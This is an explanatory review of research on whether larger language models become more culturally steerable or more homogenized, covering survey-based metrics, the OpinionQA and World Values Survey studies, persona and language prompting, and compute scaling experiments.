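# Does scaling make language models more culturally steerable or more homogenized?

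## What scaling, steering and homogenization mean, and how each is measured

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing. Researchers have asked such models survey questions about religion, family, work and politics and compared the answers with those of people in different countries. The human answers usually come from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about their values. Some researchers want to know whose opinions a widely used product reflects, and others hope to use models in place of survey respondents.

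Language models have grown much larger, which could affect their answers about culture in two opposite ways. A larger model is trained on more text about more places, so it may answer more accurately when a prompt names Nigeria or Japan. But it may also more consistently give the answers that dominate its training text, or a single stereotype for each country. The same model can show both effects, depending on what researchers measure.

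### Size, compute and post-training

Scaling means increasing a model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), its training data, or its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). A base model has learned only to predict text. Given a survey question, it may continue with an answer or with another question, since both occur in real documents. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of instructions and good responses. Reinforcement learning often follows, using feedback from people or automated scoring to make better responses more likely.

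To attribute a change to scale, a researcher has to hold everything else fixed. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) evaluated 85 base models that share one architecture and one collection of web text but differ in size and in training compute, from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. The same amount of compute can train a large network on little text or a small one on a lot. For each amount, they looked for the best split, called compute-optimal, and compared those models as compute increased.

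These controlled models are small, with at most 12 billion parameters, so Ziems and colleagues added 35 existing base models from seven families, with up to 70 billion parameters. The added models differ in training text and recipe as well as size, so a trend across them is a correlation with scale and may have other causes. Successive commercial products are even weaker evidence. A developer may change the data, post-training and size between releases, often without disclosing any of these changes, and the newer product may even be smaller.

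A different design isolates the effect of post-training by starting from one base model and testing the version that each stage of post-training produces. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) did this with Llama 3.1 70B, a base model from Meta, and three successive versions of Tulu 3, an assistant built on it. The only other difference was the prompt format. The base model cannot follow a chat format, so the study gave it the same questions as plain text to complete.

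### Steering, and four ways to lose variety

A model's default is the answer it gives when a prompt names no culture, country or person. Cultural steerability is how accurately the model's answers move toward a named culture's answers when the prompt asks for them. The prompt usually does this with a persona, a description of a person or group that the model is told to answer as. A model whose answers change a great deal when the prompt mentions Egypt, but in the wrong direction, is responsive but not steerable by this definition.

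Homogenization means loss of variety, and writers on language models use the word for four different things. A model's default answers may be close to those of one culture. A model asked to answer as Nigerians may show less disagreement than there is among real Nigerians. One model may give nearly the same story each time a user makes the same request. And models from different companies may converge, so that switching between them gives a user nothing new. A model can have one of these problems without the others. For example, a model that described the same Lagos wedding every time someone asked for a wedding story would be extremely repetitive but would not have a Western default.

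Low variety in a model's answers is not always a fault. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that if nearly everyone in a country gives the same answer, a faithful model should too. A model's variety has to be judged against the actual disagreement among the people it is meant to represent.

Pluralistic alignment is the study of how AI systems should handle disagreement among the people they serve. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) divides it into three aims. Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of opinions the public finds acceptable. Steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a view the user requests. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population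 gives it.

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic reply covers broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and leaving access as it is. A steerable model, told to put people with limited mobility first, reasons consistently from that priority. A distributional model gives the three positions in the proportions in which residents hold them, say 50, 30 and 20 percent. Doing well at one of these aims does not mean a model will do well at the others. Sorensen and colleagues warn that presenting many views can create false balance, that steering toward too broad a perspective can produce stereotypes, and that the distributional aim requires deciding whose views a general-purpose model should match.

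A prompt that names a country combines two of these aims. The model has to adopt that country's perspective, which is steering, but people in the country disagree, so a faithful response has to be a distribution of their views. Much of the apparent conflict between experiments comes from scoring only one of these aims.

### Comparing two sets of answers

For a multiple-choice question, let P(y) be the share of people in a group who choose option y, and Q(y) the model's share for that option. P is the group's opinion distribution. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

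TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Total variation distance is the fraction of answers that would have to move to another option to make two distributions of answers match. It is 0 when each option has the same share in both distributions and 1 when the distributions do not overlap. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, measure distributional alignment by averaging this distance over questions and groups, so a lower number means closer alignment.

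KL divergence measures how badly the model's shares predict the human ones:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y) / Q(y)]

KL divergence is also 0 for a perfect match, but it has no upper limit, and it heavily penalizes a model for giving no probability to a minority's answer. If a tenth of the population chooses an option that the model gives no probability, total variation distance is at least 0.1, while KL divergence is infinite.

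Entropy describes one distribution without comparing it to another:

Entropy(Q) = −Σ Q(y) log₂ Q(y)

For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 1 bit when answers split evenly and 0 when everyone agrees. Entropy ignores the order of the options, so on a ten-point scale, a population split evenly between 1 and 10 has the same entropy as one split evenly between 5 and 6, even though the first population disagrees more. For ordered scales, some researchers use the standard deviation instead. Ziaei divides the model's standard deviation by the human one, so 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's and 0 means they don't vary at all.

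All of this requires a distribution of the model's answers, and there are three common ways to get one. The first uses the probabilities that a model computes for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the developer gives access to these probabilities, a researcher can read off those for "A", "B" and "C" directly. The second is to sample answers repeatedly and count them. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, drew 500 answers to each question, whereas Meister and colleagues had the model write 30 answers in a row within one response. Small samples add error. On the questions of Meister and colleagues, even 30 draws from the true human distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. The third is to ask the model for a verbalized distribution, in which it states, for instance, that 25 percent would choose A and 45 percent C.

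The three can disagree, even when the prompt states the odds of a biased coin that the model is asked to flip. Sampling also depends on temperature, which sets how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature zero the model always picks its most probable token, so repeating the same question produces almost no variation in the answers, whatever the underlying probabilities. Changing the prompt is then the only way to get varied answers, for example by giving the model a different persona for each survey respondent.

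### Two countries and two models

Suppose 80 percent of people in country A and 40 percent in country B answer yes to a question. When prompted to answer as each country, a small model answers yes 65 percent of the time for A and 60 percent for B, while a large model answers yes 100 percent of the time for A and 0 percent for B.

| | Yes in A | Yes in B | Gap between countries | TV distance from people (A, B) | Entropy in bits (A, B) |
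|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 40% | 40 points | – | 0.72, 0.97 |
| Small model | 65% | 60% | 5 points | 0.15, 0.20 | 0.93, 0.97 |
| Large model | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 0.20, 0.40 | 0, 0 |

The large model's answers differ far more between the countries than the small model's do. The large model also gets the majority answer right in both countries, while the small model wrongly predicts that most people in country B say yes. When the task is to guess individual respondents' answers, the large model is right 70 percent of the time on average, compared with about 54 percent for answers sampled from the small model. Researchers using any of these scores would report that steerability had improved with size.

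The large model matches the full distributions less well in both countries. It shows a 100-point difference between the countries when the real difference is 40 points. It also shows no disagreement within either country, leaving out the fifth of people in country A who answer no and the two-fifths in country B who answer yes. Its KL divergence is therefore infinite.

Steerability and homogenization can rise together even under the strict definition of steerability, which requires accuracy, so a single score cannot settle the question. The previous example arguably fails that definition because the distances grew, but a milder one meets it. A model that answered yes 90 percent of the time for A and 30 percent for B would be 0.10 from the humans in each country, closer than the small model in both cases. Its entropies would be 0.47 and 0.88 bits, lower than those of the small model and the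 humans.

Ziaei found this combination in a real model. Further training on World Values Survey answers raised the rate at which one Tulu 3 version matched individual respondents from 49.7 to 57.9 percent and brought its answer distributions closer to the human ones, but the spread of its answers fell from 0.64 to 0.50 of the human standard deviation. For Nigeria the spread after training was 0.11, though figures for individual countries are rough because there were only six test questions. Ordinary post-training had already cut the spread from 1.22 in the base model to 0.59 in the instruction-tuned version, while raising accuracy by 0.9 points. Part of that drop was the removal of excess scatter, since the base model's answers varied more than people's.

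### Countries as cultures, surveys as values

Nearly every experiment of this kind treats a country as a culture. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) argue that this is justified only if people within a country have similar values and people in different countries have different ones. They pooled 558 studies that used the psychologist Geert Hofstede's dimensions of cultural values and found that about 80 percent of the variation in values was within countries. Borders often have little to do with shared values. They give the example of Nigeria, which the British created in 1914 by merging two neighboring colonies for administrative convenience.

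*On "Nationology"* (Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, 2021) defends the nation as a unit for studying culture. They argue that culture is by definition collective, so variation between individuals is the wrong thing to measure. Once they averaged World Values Survey answers over towns and regions, nations accounted for most of the remaining variation in values, and ethnic, linguistic and religious groups added very little.

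The two findings can be reconciled. In the example above, the countries differ by 40 points, a large gap, yet if their populations were equal, 83 percent of the variance would still lie within them. National distributions can therefore still be a meaningful target when most variation is within countries, but the national majority's answer can't be treated as any given resident's answer.

A model can also match a national distribution while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other choose some option, and a model that swaps the two figures. The national total is 50 percent for both the model and the population, so the distance between them is zero, but the distance within each group is 0.6. Similarly, a model can match the answers to each question separately but miss how they go together. For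 example, people who value deference to authority may also tend to put family first. Williams and colleagues compared persona prompts with a model fine-tuned on text from particular groups. The fine-tuned model came closer on individual questions and the personas did marginally better on how answers go together, but neither reproduced the human pattern.

*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) draws on anthropology to argue that nation-states are political constructions, and that using them as cultural units flattens identities that overlap, change and are open to dispute. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) adds that cultures change while test sets stay the same. The survey data have this problem too. More than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions answered the shared questions of the World Values Survey and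 the European Values Study between 2017 and 2022, according to the latter's *new dataset versions*. The World Values Survey started its next wave in January 2024, with fieldwork planned into 2026. A model trained on more recent text may give different answers from the 2017–2022 respondents partly because opinion has shifted.

A questionnaire designed for people may also fail to measure anything stable in a model. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions to five leading models and changed only the order of the options and whether the model replied with a number or in words. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

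Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared the noise in each model's answers, from random sampling and from rewording the prompt, with the differences between models. The noise was larger than those differences in 49 of 117 model-question pairs. That may be an overestimate, because they added the two sources of noise together, which gives a higher total than treating them as independent errors. Still, changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model 2.4 units on a standard map of world values, about the distance between some countries, though it hardly moved another model. If a small and a large model differ by no more than such a shift, the difference cannot count as an effect of scale unless it persists across wordings, and even an answer that persists may still be a stereotype.

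## Asking a model to answer as another country: survey tests since 2023

Two studies from 2023 shaped how researchers test whether a model can answer as a particular group of people. The first, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), dealt with groups inside the United States. It introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and family life. The questions come from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, ran between 2017 and 2021. Pew also records respondents' age, income, religion and politics, so the researchers could calculate an opinion distribution for the whole population and for each of 60 demographic groups.

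They read nine models' answers from the probabilities of the option letters and compared them with people's answers using the Wasserstein distance. Unlike total variation distance, it also counts how far each answer would have to move to make two distributions match. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away, and a model that always answers "not at all" is three steps away. Total variation distance would be 1 for both. For a question with N ordered options, the score is

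score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the smallest average number of steps per answer that makes the two distributions match. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The researchers average it over questions and call it representativeness when the prompt names no group.

This score favors models that spread their answers across the options. If people split 10, 30, 40 and 20 percent across four options, a model that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.90 without using any information about people's opinions. A model that picks the most common answer every time scores only 0.77.

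That makes the comparison by size hard to interpret. The nine models included a smaller and a larger base model from both OpenAI and AI21 Labs. When their answers were compared with those of political moderates, OpenAI's 350-million-parameter model scored 0.822 and its 175-billion-parameter model scored 0.792. The smaller model also scored higher for every other demographic group. AI21's models, with 17 and 178 billion parameters, scored 0.810 and 0.814. Greater size brought almost no gain on this measure, but a small model that spread its answers evenly would have scored well regardless of what it had learned.

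Post-training made a bigger difference, at least for OpenAI's models. The company's text-davinci-003, which also has 175 billion parameters but was trained on human feedback, scored 0.705 with moderates. It typically gave more than 99 percent of the probability to a single option, such as approval of President Biden. Its answers were closest to those of liberal, educated and well-off Americans, whereas the base models' answers were closest to those of moderates and people on lower incomes. Post-training may not be the only cause, because text-davinci-003 derives from a different base model than the one it was compared with. AI21's post-trained version of its 17-billion-parameter model scored 0.804, hardly different from the original.

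To test steering, Santurkar and colleagues chose 22 groups and 500 questions on which the groups often disagree. They used three kinds of prompt to tell the model which group to represent: an earlier survey answer, a short biographical reply, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question they kept whichever version came closest to the group's real answers, so the results are a best case. The gains were still modest, and models that had represented some groups better than others continued to do so after steering.

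The 350-million-parameter model was the only one that did not generally improve when the group was named, perhaps because a very small model cannot use the instruction. With the group named, OpenAI's large base model scored higher than the small one for all 22 groups, but by no more than 0.022. AI21's larger model, with ten times the 17 billion parameters of its smaller one, scored slightly lower than the smaller one for 21 of the 22.

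### From American groups to countries

A few months later, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, combines 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey. The study tested one post-trained model from the AI company Anthropic, so it provides no evidence about the effect of model size. SimBench, a later and larger benchmark, reuses both sets of questions and compares models of different sizes.

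The model's default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, its answers were far from those of nearly every country. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent. In the surveys, 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy.

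The researchers then asked how someone from a named country would answer, for six countries. On average, the model's answers became most similar to those of the country in the prompt, as a steerable model's should, but it made large errors on some questions. One was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model gave "morally unacceptable" 0.8 percent by default and 73.9 percent when asked about Russians. In the survey, about 31 percent of Russians chose that answer, the same share as among Americans. Another 42 percent of Russians chose "morally acceptable", which the model gave 0.5 percent. The model's explanation of its choice mentioned traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

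Durmus and colleagues worried that such answers rest on superficial associations between a country and a set of values, and that steering can therefore produce harmful stereotypes. The Russian example supports this concern, because the prompt moved the model 73 points on an answer that Russians and Americans give equally often. The model also left out the largest group of Russians, so the prompt made it look more sensitive to culture while erasing disagreement within the country. Other researchers have since looked for the same problem in predictions about individual respondents.

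Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish worked less well than naming a country. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. The two methods could even produce opposite answers. The model defended free speech when asked in Turkish whether the government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests, but when asked how a Turk would answer, it said the government should, which was the view of 57 percent of Turkish respondents.

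The researchers also varied how much they trained the model on human feedback, and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions it resembled. OpenAI's models, by contrast, shifted toward the opinions of liberal and educated Americans. The two companies used different training methods and different people to give feedback, so neither result necessarily applies to post-training in general.

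### Naming the country or changing the language

Later studies disagree about how much the language of a prompt matters. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) gave 144 World Values Survey questions to eight post-trained models, including GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They count seven models in the text but list eight in their results. Each model gave a verbalized distribution, which the researchers scored with the OpinionQA formula.

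When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were closest to those of people in countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile, and least close to those of people in Egypt, Libya, Myanmar and Bangladesh. DeepSeek-R1 followed the same pattern and was not especially close to China. Liu and colleagues also averaged the human answers from all 66 countries and regions into one fixed set. For three of the eight models, this average was at least as close to every country's answers as the model's own answers were.

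They then tried to steer the models toward ten countries, each surveyed in only one language. The table gives the eight models' average score for five of these countries.

| Target country | English, no country named | Local language, no country named | English, country named | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| Germany | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
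| Vietnam | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.815 | 0.840 |
| South Korea | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.859 | 0.864 |
| Uruguay | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.873 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that changing the language steers models more effectively than existing methods, but the table supports a weaker claim. Using the local language alone worked about as well as naming the country for China and Germany, much better for Vietnam, and worse for South Korea and Uruguay. It was most useful when added to other methods. Across all the models, countries and methods, translating the prompt helped in over 82 percent of 240 comparisons. It did little for Uruguay, perhaps because Spanish is spoken in a dozen of the surveyed countries and so steers a model toward their average.

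They also gave the models the real answer distributions for five other questions from the target country as examples. This raised the average for China to 0.860 in English and 0.877 in Chinese, the best result for that country. But the method requires survey data from the country, which a user who just types "answer as a Chinese person" does not provide.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL in 2026, reached a different conclusion about language. The study put 63 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and Geert Hofstede's questionnaire on cultural values to ten models in 11 languages. Both the language and the named culture changed the answers, but naming the culture brought them closer to people's answers than translating the questions did. Doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. The study was designed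 to test prompts and compared models of different origin, so it does not isolate the effect of model size.

Differences in design could explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues scored the full distribution of answers, which the models stated as percentages, while *LLMs and Cultural Values* compared single answers with national averages. A translated prompt might improve a model's estimate of how many people hold a minority view without changing the one answer it picks. The choice of test may also partly explain the disagreement with Durmus and colleagues, who looked at which country's answers the model's answers to translated prompts most resembled. Those answers can move toward Russia's while remaining closer to those of the United States.

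Two studies could find different average effects of language in the same model if they ask different questions. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (2026) tested more than thirty multilingual models of various sizes, some post-trained and some not, on multiple-choice questions about values. The larger, instruction-tuned models gave more consistent answers overall. All the consistent instruction-tuned models answered differently in different languages, but only on certain questions.

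### Model size within one family

Most of these studies compare products, but Liu and colleagues also ran part of their test on six sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. All six were post-trained versions, so the comparison cannot show how size affects a base model, but it is much closer to a scaling experiment than a comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5 is.

| Parameters | China: not named, English | China: named, English | China: named, Chinese | Germany: not named, English | Germany: named, English | Germany: named, German |
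|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.719 | 0.721 | 0.702 | 0.736 | 0.742 | 0.743 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.756 | 0.768 | 0.776 | 0.763 |
| 3 billion | 0.761 | 0.757 | 0.774 | 0.740 | 0.742 | 0.790 |
| 7 billion | 0.796 | 0.799 | 0.818 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| 14 billion | 0.816 | 0.825 | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.867 | 0.855 |
| 72 billion | 0.827 | 0.832 | 0.863 | 0.854 | 0.860 | 0.890 |

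Larger models scored higher mostly because they were better at estimating how people answer such questions, or at stating a plausible distribution, whichever country the researchers compared them with. Even with no country named, the score for China rose by 0.108 from the smallest model to the largest. Naming China or Germany in English never added more than 0.01 at any size. Researchers who reported only the scores after steering would see a steep rise with size and could easily mistake it for growing steerability.

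The Chinese prompts give better evidence that steering itself improves. Compared with the plain English question, naming China in Chinese lowered the smallest model's score by 0.017 and raised the largest model's by 0.036. This may simply be because small models understand Chinese instructions less well. The German results are less regular. Naming Germany in German raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 0.050, lowered the scores of the 7- and 14-billion models, and raised the largest model's by 0.036. These results cover only two countries and one model family, so they are weak evidence that larger models respond better to the language of the prompt.

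Newer products sometimes respond more strongly to the name of a country. Naming China in an English prompt raised GPT-3.5's score by 0.003, GPT-4's by about 0.01 and GPT-5's by 0.06. For Germany, the gains were much closer together, at 0.020, 0.027 and 0.030. But these are successive products, and GPT-5 also reasons before it answers, so we can't attribute the increase to scale.

### What a persona leaves in place

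Even when naming a country helps, a model can keep its default cultural bias. Tao and colleagues compared five successive GPT models, in work reviewed by Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*. In the later versions, naming a country brought the answers closer to survey data for 71 to 81 percent of countries, but a Western default remained. *LLMs and Cultural Values* likewise found that no prompt overcame the ten models' bias toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Regardless of where they came from, the models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on a few, such as social tolerance.

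Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, found a similar residue in a different task. Developers often use models to judge the output of other models, and the researchers wanted to know whose taste these judges share. They made 626 images of food, clothing and buildings, half American and half Chinese, looking for subjects that Americans and Chinese people see differently. Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, for example, while people in mainland China see it as fresh and reliable. Five American and five Chinese raters scored the images from 1 to 5. The raters agreed well within each group, but the two groups' scores for an image differed by 1.77 points on average.

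Six models then rated the images, three from American developers (including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5) and three from Chinese ones. American and Chinese personas moved the ratings in the expected direction, but five of the six models moved further toward the Chinese raters than toward the American raters. On the Chinese images, five of the six stayed closer to the Chinese raters than to the American ones even when told to answer as an American. The prompt's language and the persona's level of detail made little difference.

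Leniency could explain these results even if the models do not hold Chinese views. The models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, and the Chinese raters were the more lenient group on many of the disputed images, so a judge that avoids low marks will seem closer to them. With a different selection of images, it might seem closer to the American raters. Lee and colleagues argue that a cultural lean remains after an American persona has partly corrected this leniency, but their evidence for a separate lean is weaker than their evidence for leniency. On images that the American raters scored 2 or lower, even the strongest American personas got the models to score that low only 22 to 27 percent of the time, so much of the leniency remained.

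Giving the models examples did not fix the problem. When the researchers first showed them five rated images, the models' ratings of Chinese images moved slightly further from the American raters' scores, whichever group had rated the examples. Liu and colleagues had found that examples help, but their examples contained a country's full answer distributions. Lee and colleagues used one image for each score from 1 to 5, from which a model can learn much less about how often a group gives low marks.

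The study compared products and did not vary model size. It had only ten raters, all fluent in both cultures, which probably made the two groups more alike than typical Americans and Chinese. Models from American and Chinese developers differed by only about 0.1 points on the five-point scale.

Czolgowski and Iyasele also found that no model did best on its own country when they surveyed an American, a Polish and a Chinese model. They used 63 personas, each combining one of the three countries with a sex, an age group and a level of education. The worst result came from the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, on Chinese personas. But Qwen3-4B has only 4 billion parameters, while the other two have 11 and 12 billion, so its size may have contributed as much as its training data.

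They then fine-tuned each model on the five personas it had matched worst. This reduced the Polish model's error by 16.8 percent, but the personas it matched worst changed from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people. That study used small open models. The newest models in any of these tests, used by Lee and colleagues, date from spring 2026 or earlier.

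## The World Values Survey under controlled increases in training compute

The comparison of six sizes of Qwen2.5 used only post-trained models. Ziems and colleagues ran a more controlled test on base models, measuring how well the models predict answers to the World Values Survey. The test centered on 85 models that Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) had trained for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, a study of which kinds of text gain most from scale. These models differ in little besides size and the amount of English web text they trained on.

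### A questionnaire with the last answer missing

Durmus and colleagues had asked a model about whole countries. Ziems and colleagues divided each country's respondents into groups by sex, age, education, social class, religiosity and urban or rural residence. A base model can't reliably follow an instruction to answer as a member of such a group, so they wrote each prompt as a partly completed questionnaire. In one example, the completed answers describe a working-class millennial woman in rural Bangladesh who has a primary education and considers religion very important. The last question asks how important family is in her life and offers four options. The model's probabilities for these options are its prediction for people like her, which the researchers scored by its KL divergence from the answers such people gave in the survey.

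Ziems and colleagues kept a question only if at least 30 people in the group had answered it, which left 17 countries and regions. Ten are in South, Southeast or East Asia (India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Myanmar, Thailand, Vietnam, Indonesia, China, Hong Kong and South Korea), and the others are Turkey, Egypt, Tunisia, Libya, Nigeria, Canada and Bolivia. The United States and all of Western Europe are missing, perhaps because of the 30-person rule. The joint data of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study have about 1,700 respondents per country, so 30 people are nearly 2 percent of a typical sample, and few combinations of six attributes are that common. The rule favors countries where many people share the same profile. Within each country it favors the most common profiles, so the test mostly excludes minorities, whose views a model is most likely to miss.

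### The trend with compute

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. With 10^20 operations, a developer can train a 200-million-parameter model on about 80 billion tokens or a 12-billion-parameter model on only 1.4 billion. Using the compute-optimal model at each level, the researchers fitted a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's error to the compute used to train it. They give its general form as

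log L = β log C + α

where L is the error (here the KL divergence), C is the compute, α sets the starting level, and β is the slope, which is negative if models improve.

The divergence fell steadily as compute rose, and the fitted line accounted for 85 percent of its variation (r² = 0.85). In the same test on two other tasks, predicting people's choices in psychology experiments and Americans' later answers in a long-running survey, the figures were 97 and 88 percent. The line is fitted only to the best model at each level of compute, so it rests on far fewer than 85 points. Still, the divergence fell with compute in all 17 regions. Ziems and colleagues call the result surprising because web text has little coverage of these populations and nobody trained the models to predict surveys.

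The trend is clean partly because of how the researchers scored the answers. Held and colleagues compared scoring methods on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. When they used only the probability of the option's letter, scale accounted for 28 percent of the variation in error. When they used the probability of the letter and the option's full text together, it accounted for 61 percent. The models' best accuracy was nearly the same under both methods. Ziems and colleagues adopted the second method. Scoring only the letters might show a much noisier trend in the same models.

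Divergence could fall with scale even if larger models were no more steerable. Liu and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models matched people in China better even when the prompt named no country. A larger base model may also have learned that most people everywhere say family is very important, which would lower its divergence for every group even if it had learned nothing specific to Bangladesh. Ziems and colleagues did not report results for prompts that leave out the group or name the wrong one. The 85 models are public, so another researcher could test those prompts. If the gain from naming the right group grew with compute, that would be direct evidence that scale improves steerability.

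A lower divergence also doesn't guarantee the right amount of disagreement within a group. Suppose 80 percent of a group answers yes. A small model that puts 65 percent on yes has a KL divergence of 0.078 bits, and a large model that puts 90 percent on yes has a divergence of 0.064 bits. The large model scores better, even though the error has changed from too much disagreement to too little. But a model that collapsed onto the majority answer would have a very high KL divergence, so the steady improvement is good evidence that larger base models in this range don't collapse that way.

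### Larger models and general ability

The 85 controlled models are weak by current standards, and some of the 35 existing base models that the researchers added are far more capable. One of them, Yi 1.5 34B, was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it took about 7 × 10^23 operations by the estimate above, over 7,000 times as many as the largest controlled run.

Because these models also differ in training text and methods, Ziems and colleagues related the models' survey predictions to general ability instead of compute. They combined the models' results on benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, reasoning and programming into one score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then calculated how much of the variation in KL divergence this score accounts for in each region.

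The figure was 60 percent for Canada, 8 percent for Myanmar and 6.4 percent for Pakistan. A model that does well on benchmarks is therefore usually better than others at predicting Canadians' opinions, but not noticeably better at predicting Pakistanis'. For Canada, two common-sense tests, Winograd (a correlation of −0.78) and HellaSwag (−0.73), best predicted low divergence. Programming was the weakest predictor, at −0.38. The researchers infer that predicting opinions depends less on formal reasoning than on knowing how people typically think. Another possibility is that common-sense tests written in English partly measure familiarity with everyday life in North America, which would help with Canada and do little for Myanmar.

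The researchers attribute the differences between countries to the training text. They took a random sample of one billion tokens from the text used to train the controlled models and counted mentions of ten large cities in each country, leaving out ambiguous names such as Hyderabad, which is a city in both Pakistan and India. They list these counts for eight countries:

| Country | Mentions of its cities |
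|---|---|
| Canada | 27,107 |
| China | 15,235 |
| India | 12,601 |
| Tunisia | 4,215 |
| Libya | 3,862 |
| South Korea | 3,717 |
| Pakistan | 3,627 |
| Myanmar | 761 |

The more often a country's cities appeared, the more closely benchmark scores tracked how well models predicted its people's answers. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.8, and the ordinary correlation with the logarithm of the counts was 0.7. If the calculation used only these eight countries, the 0.7 is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0 to 0.94. City names are also a rough measure of how much a model can learn about a country. Libya's count includes Tripoli, which is also the name of a city in Lebanon, and English web text probably doesn't contain more information about Libya than about South Korea, as the counts suggest it does.

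The more serious problem is that the counts correlate with how tightly benchmark scores predict a model's divergence, which measures neither how well models predict a country's people nor how fast they improve. More mentions of a country's cities did not always go with better predictions. Indian cities appeared almost 17 times as often as Burmese ones, and the lowest divergence that any of the 35 models reached was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar, the best and worst of the regions, which fits the idea that more text helps. But Canadian cities appeared more than twice as often as Indian ones, and the lowest divergence for Canada was no lower than India's.

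Even the best of these scores reflects large errors. On a yes-or-no question where people split evenly, a model has a divergence of 0.23 if it puts 76 percent (using base-2 logarithms) or 80 percent (using natural logarithms) on one answer. A divergence of 0.48 corresponds to 85 or 89 percent. The averages also depend on the questions. If people split 10, 30, 40 and 20 percent across four options, a model that gives each option 25 percent has a divergence of 0.15 bits. If they split 90, 8, 1 and 1 percent, the same model's divergence is 1.44 bits. Some of the difference between India and Myanmar could therefore come from how strongly each country's respondents agree with one another.

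Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that divergences of this size significantly distort the distributions. They still advise social scientists who study well-represented populations to start investing in simulated surveys for uses such as pilot studies. This advice depends on the trend continuing, since they expect simulation to become cheaper, faster and more reliable than surveying people in countries like Canada and China.

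### A weak correlation is not a slow improvement

From the benchmark results, the researchers conclude that simulations of under-represented populations will improve more slowly with scale. This needs a further step, because a correlation measures how closely points follow a line, while the slope measures how steep the line is. The two are related by

slope = r × (spread of divergence ÷ spread of benchmark scores)

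where r is the correlation and each spread is a standard deviation across models. The 35 models' benchmark scores are the same whichever country they are asked about. Ignoring the sign, r is 0.77 for Canada and 0.28 for Myanmar. If the models' divergences varied 2.7 times as much for Myanmar as for Canada, the two lines would be equally steep despite the very different correlations.

The researchers report that the tasks least related to general ability also tend to have the flattest slopes against benchmark scores, but slopes against compute can be different. For Myanmar, benchmark scores account for only 8 percent of the variation in divergence among the 35 models. Among the controlled models, which share one architecture and one body of training text, compute accounts for 90 percent of the variation, with a slope of −0.25, so predictions about Myanmar improved very regularly as compute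 increased.

One explanation for the contrast is that the 35 models were trained on different text. Developers choose training text partly to raise benchmark scores, and text that helps with mathematics and programming may contain nothing about Myanmar. A model could then score higher on the benchmarks without learning anything about the country. The controlled models are all trained on the same kind of text, so a model that learns more in general also learns more from whatever that text contains about Myanmar.

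Ziems and colleagues plot all 17 compute curves but discuss only Myanmar's slope in their argument. They base their case for slower improvement on the benchmark results. Comparing all 17 slopes would show whether under-represented countries fall behind.

### Would 83 times the compute be enough for Myanmar?

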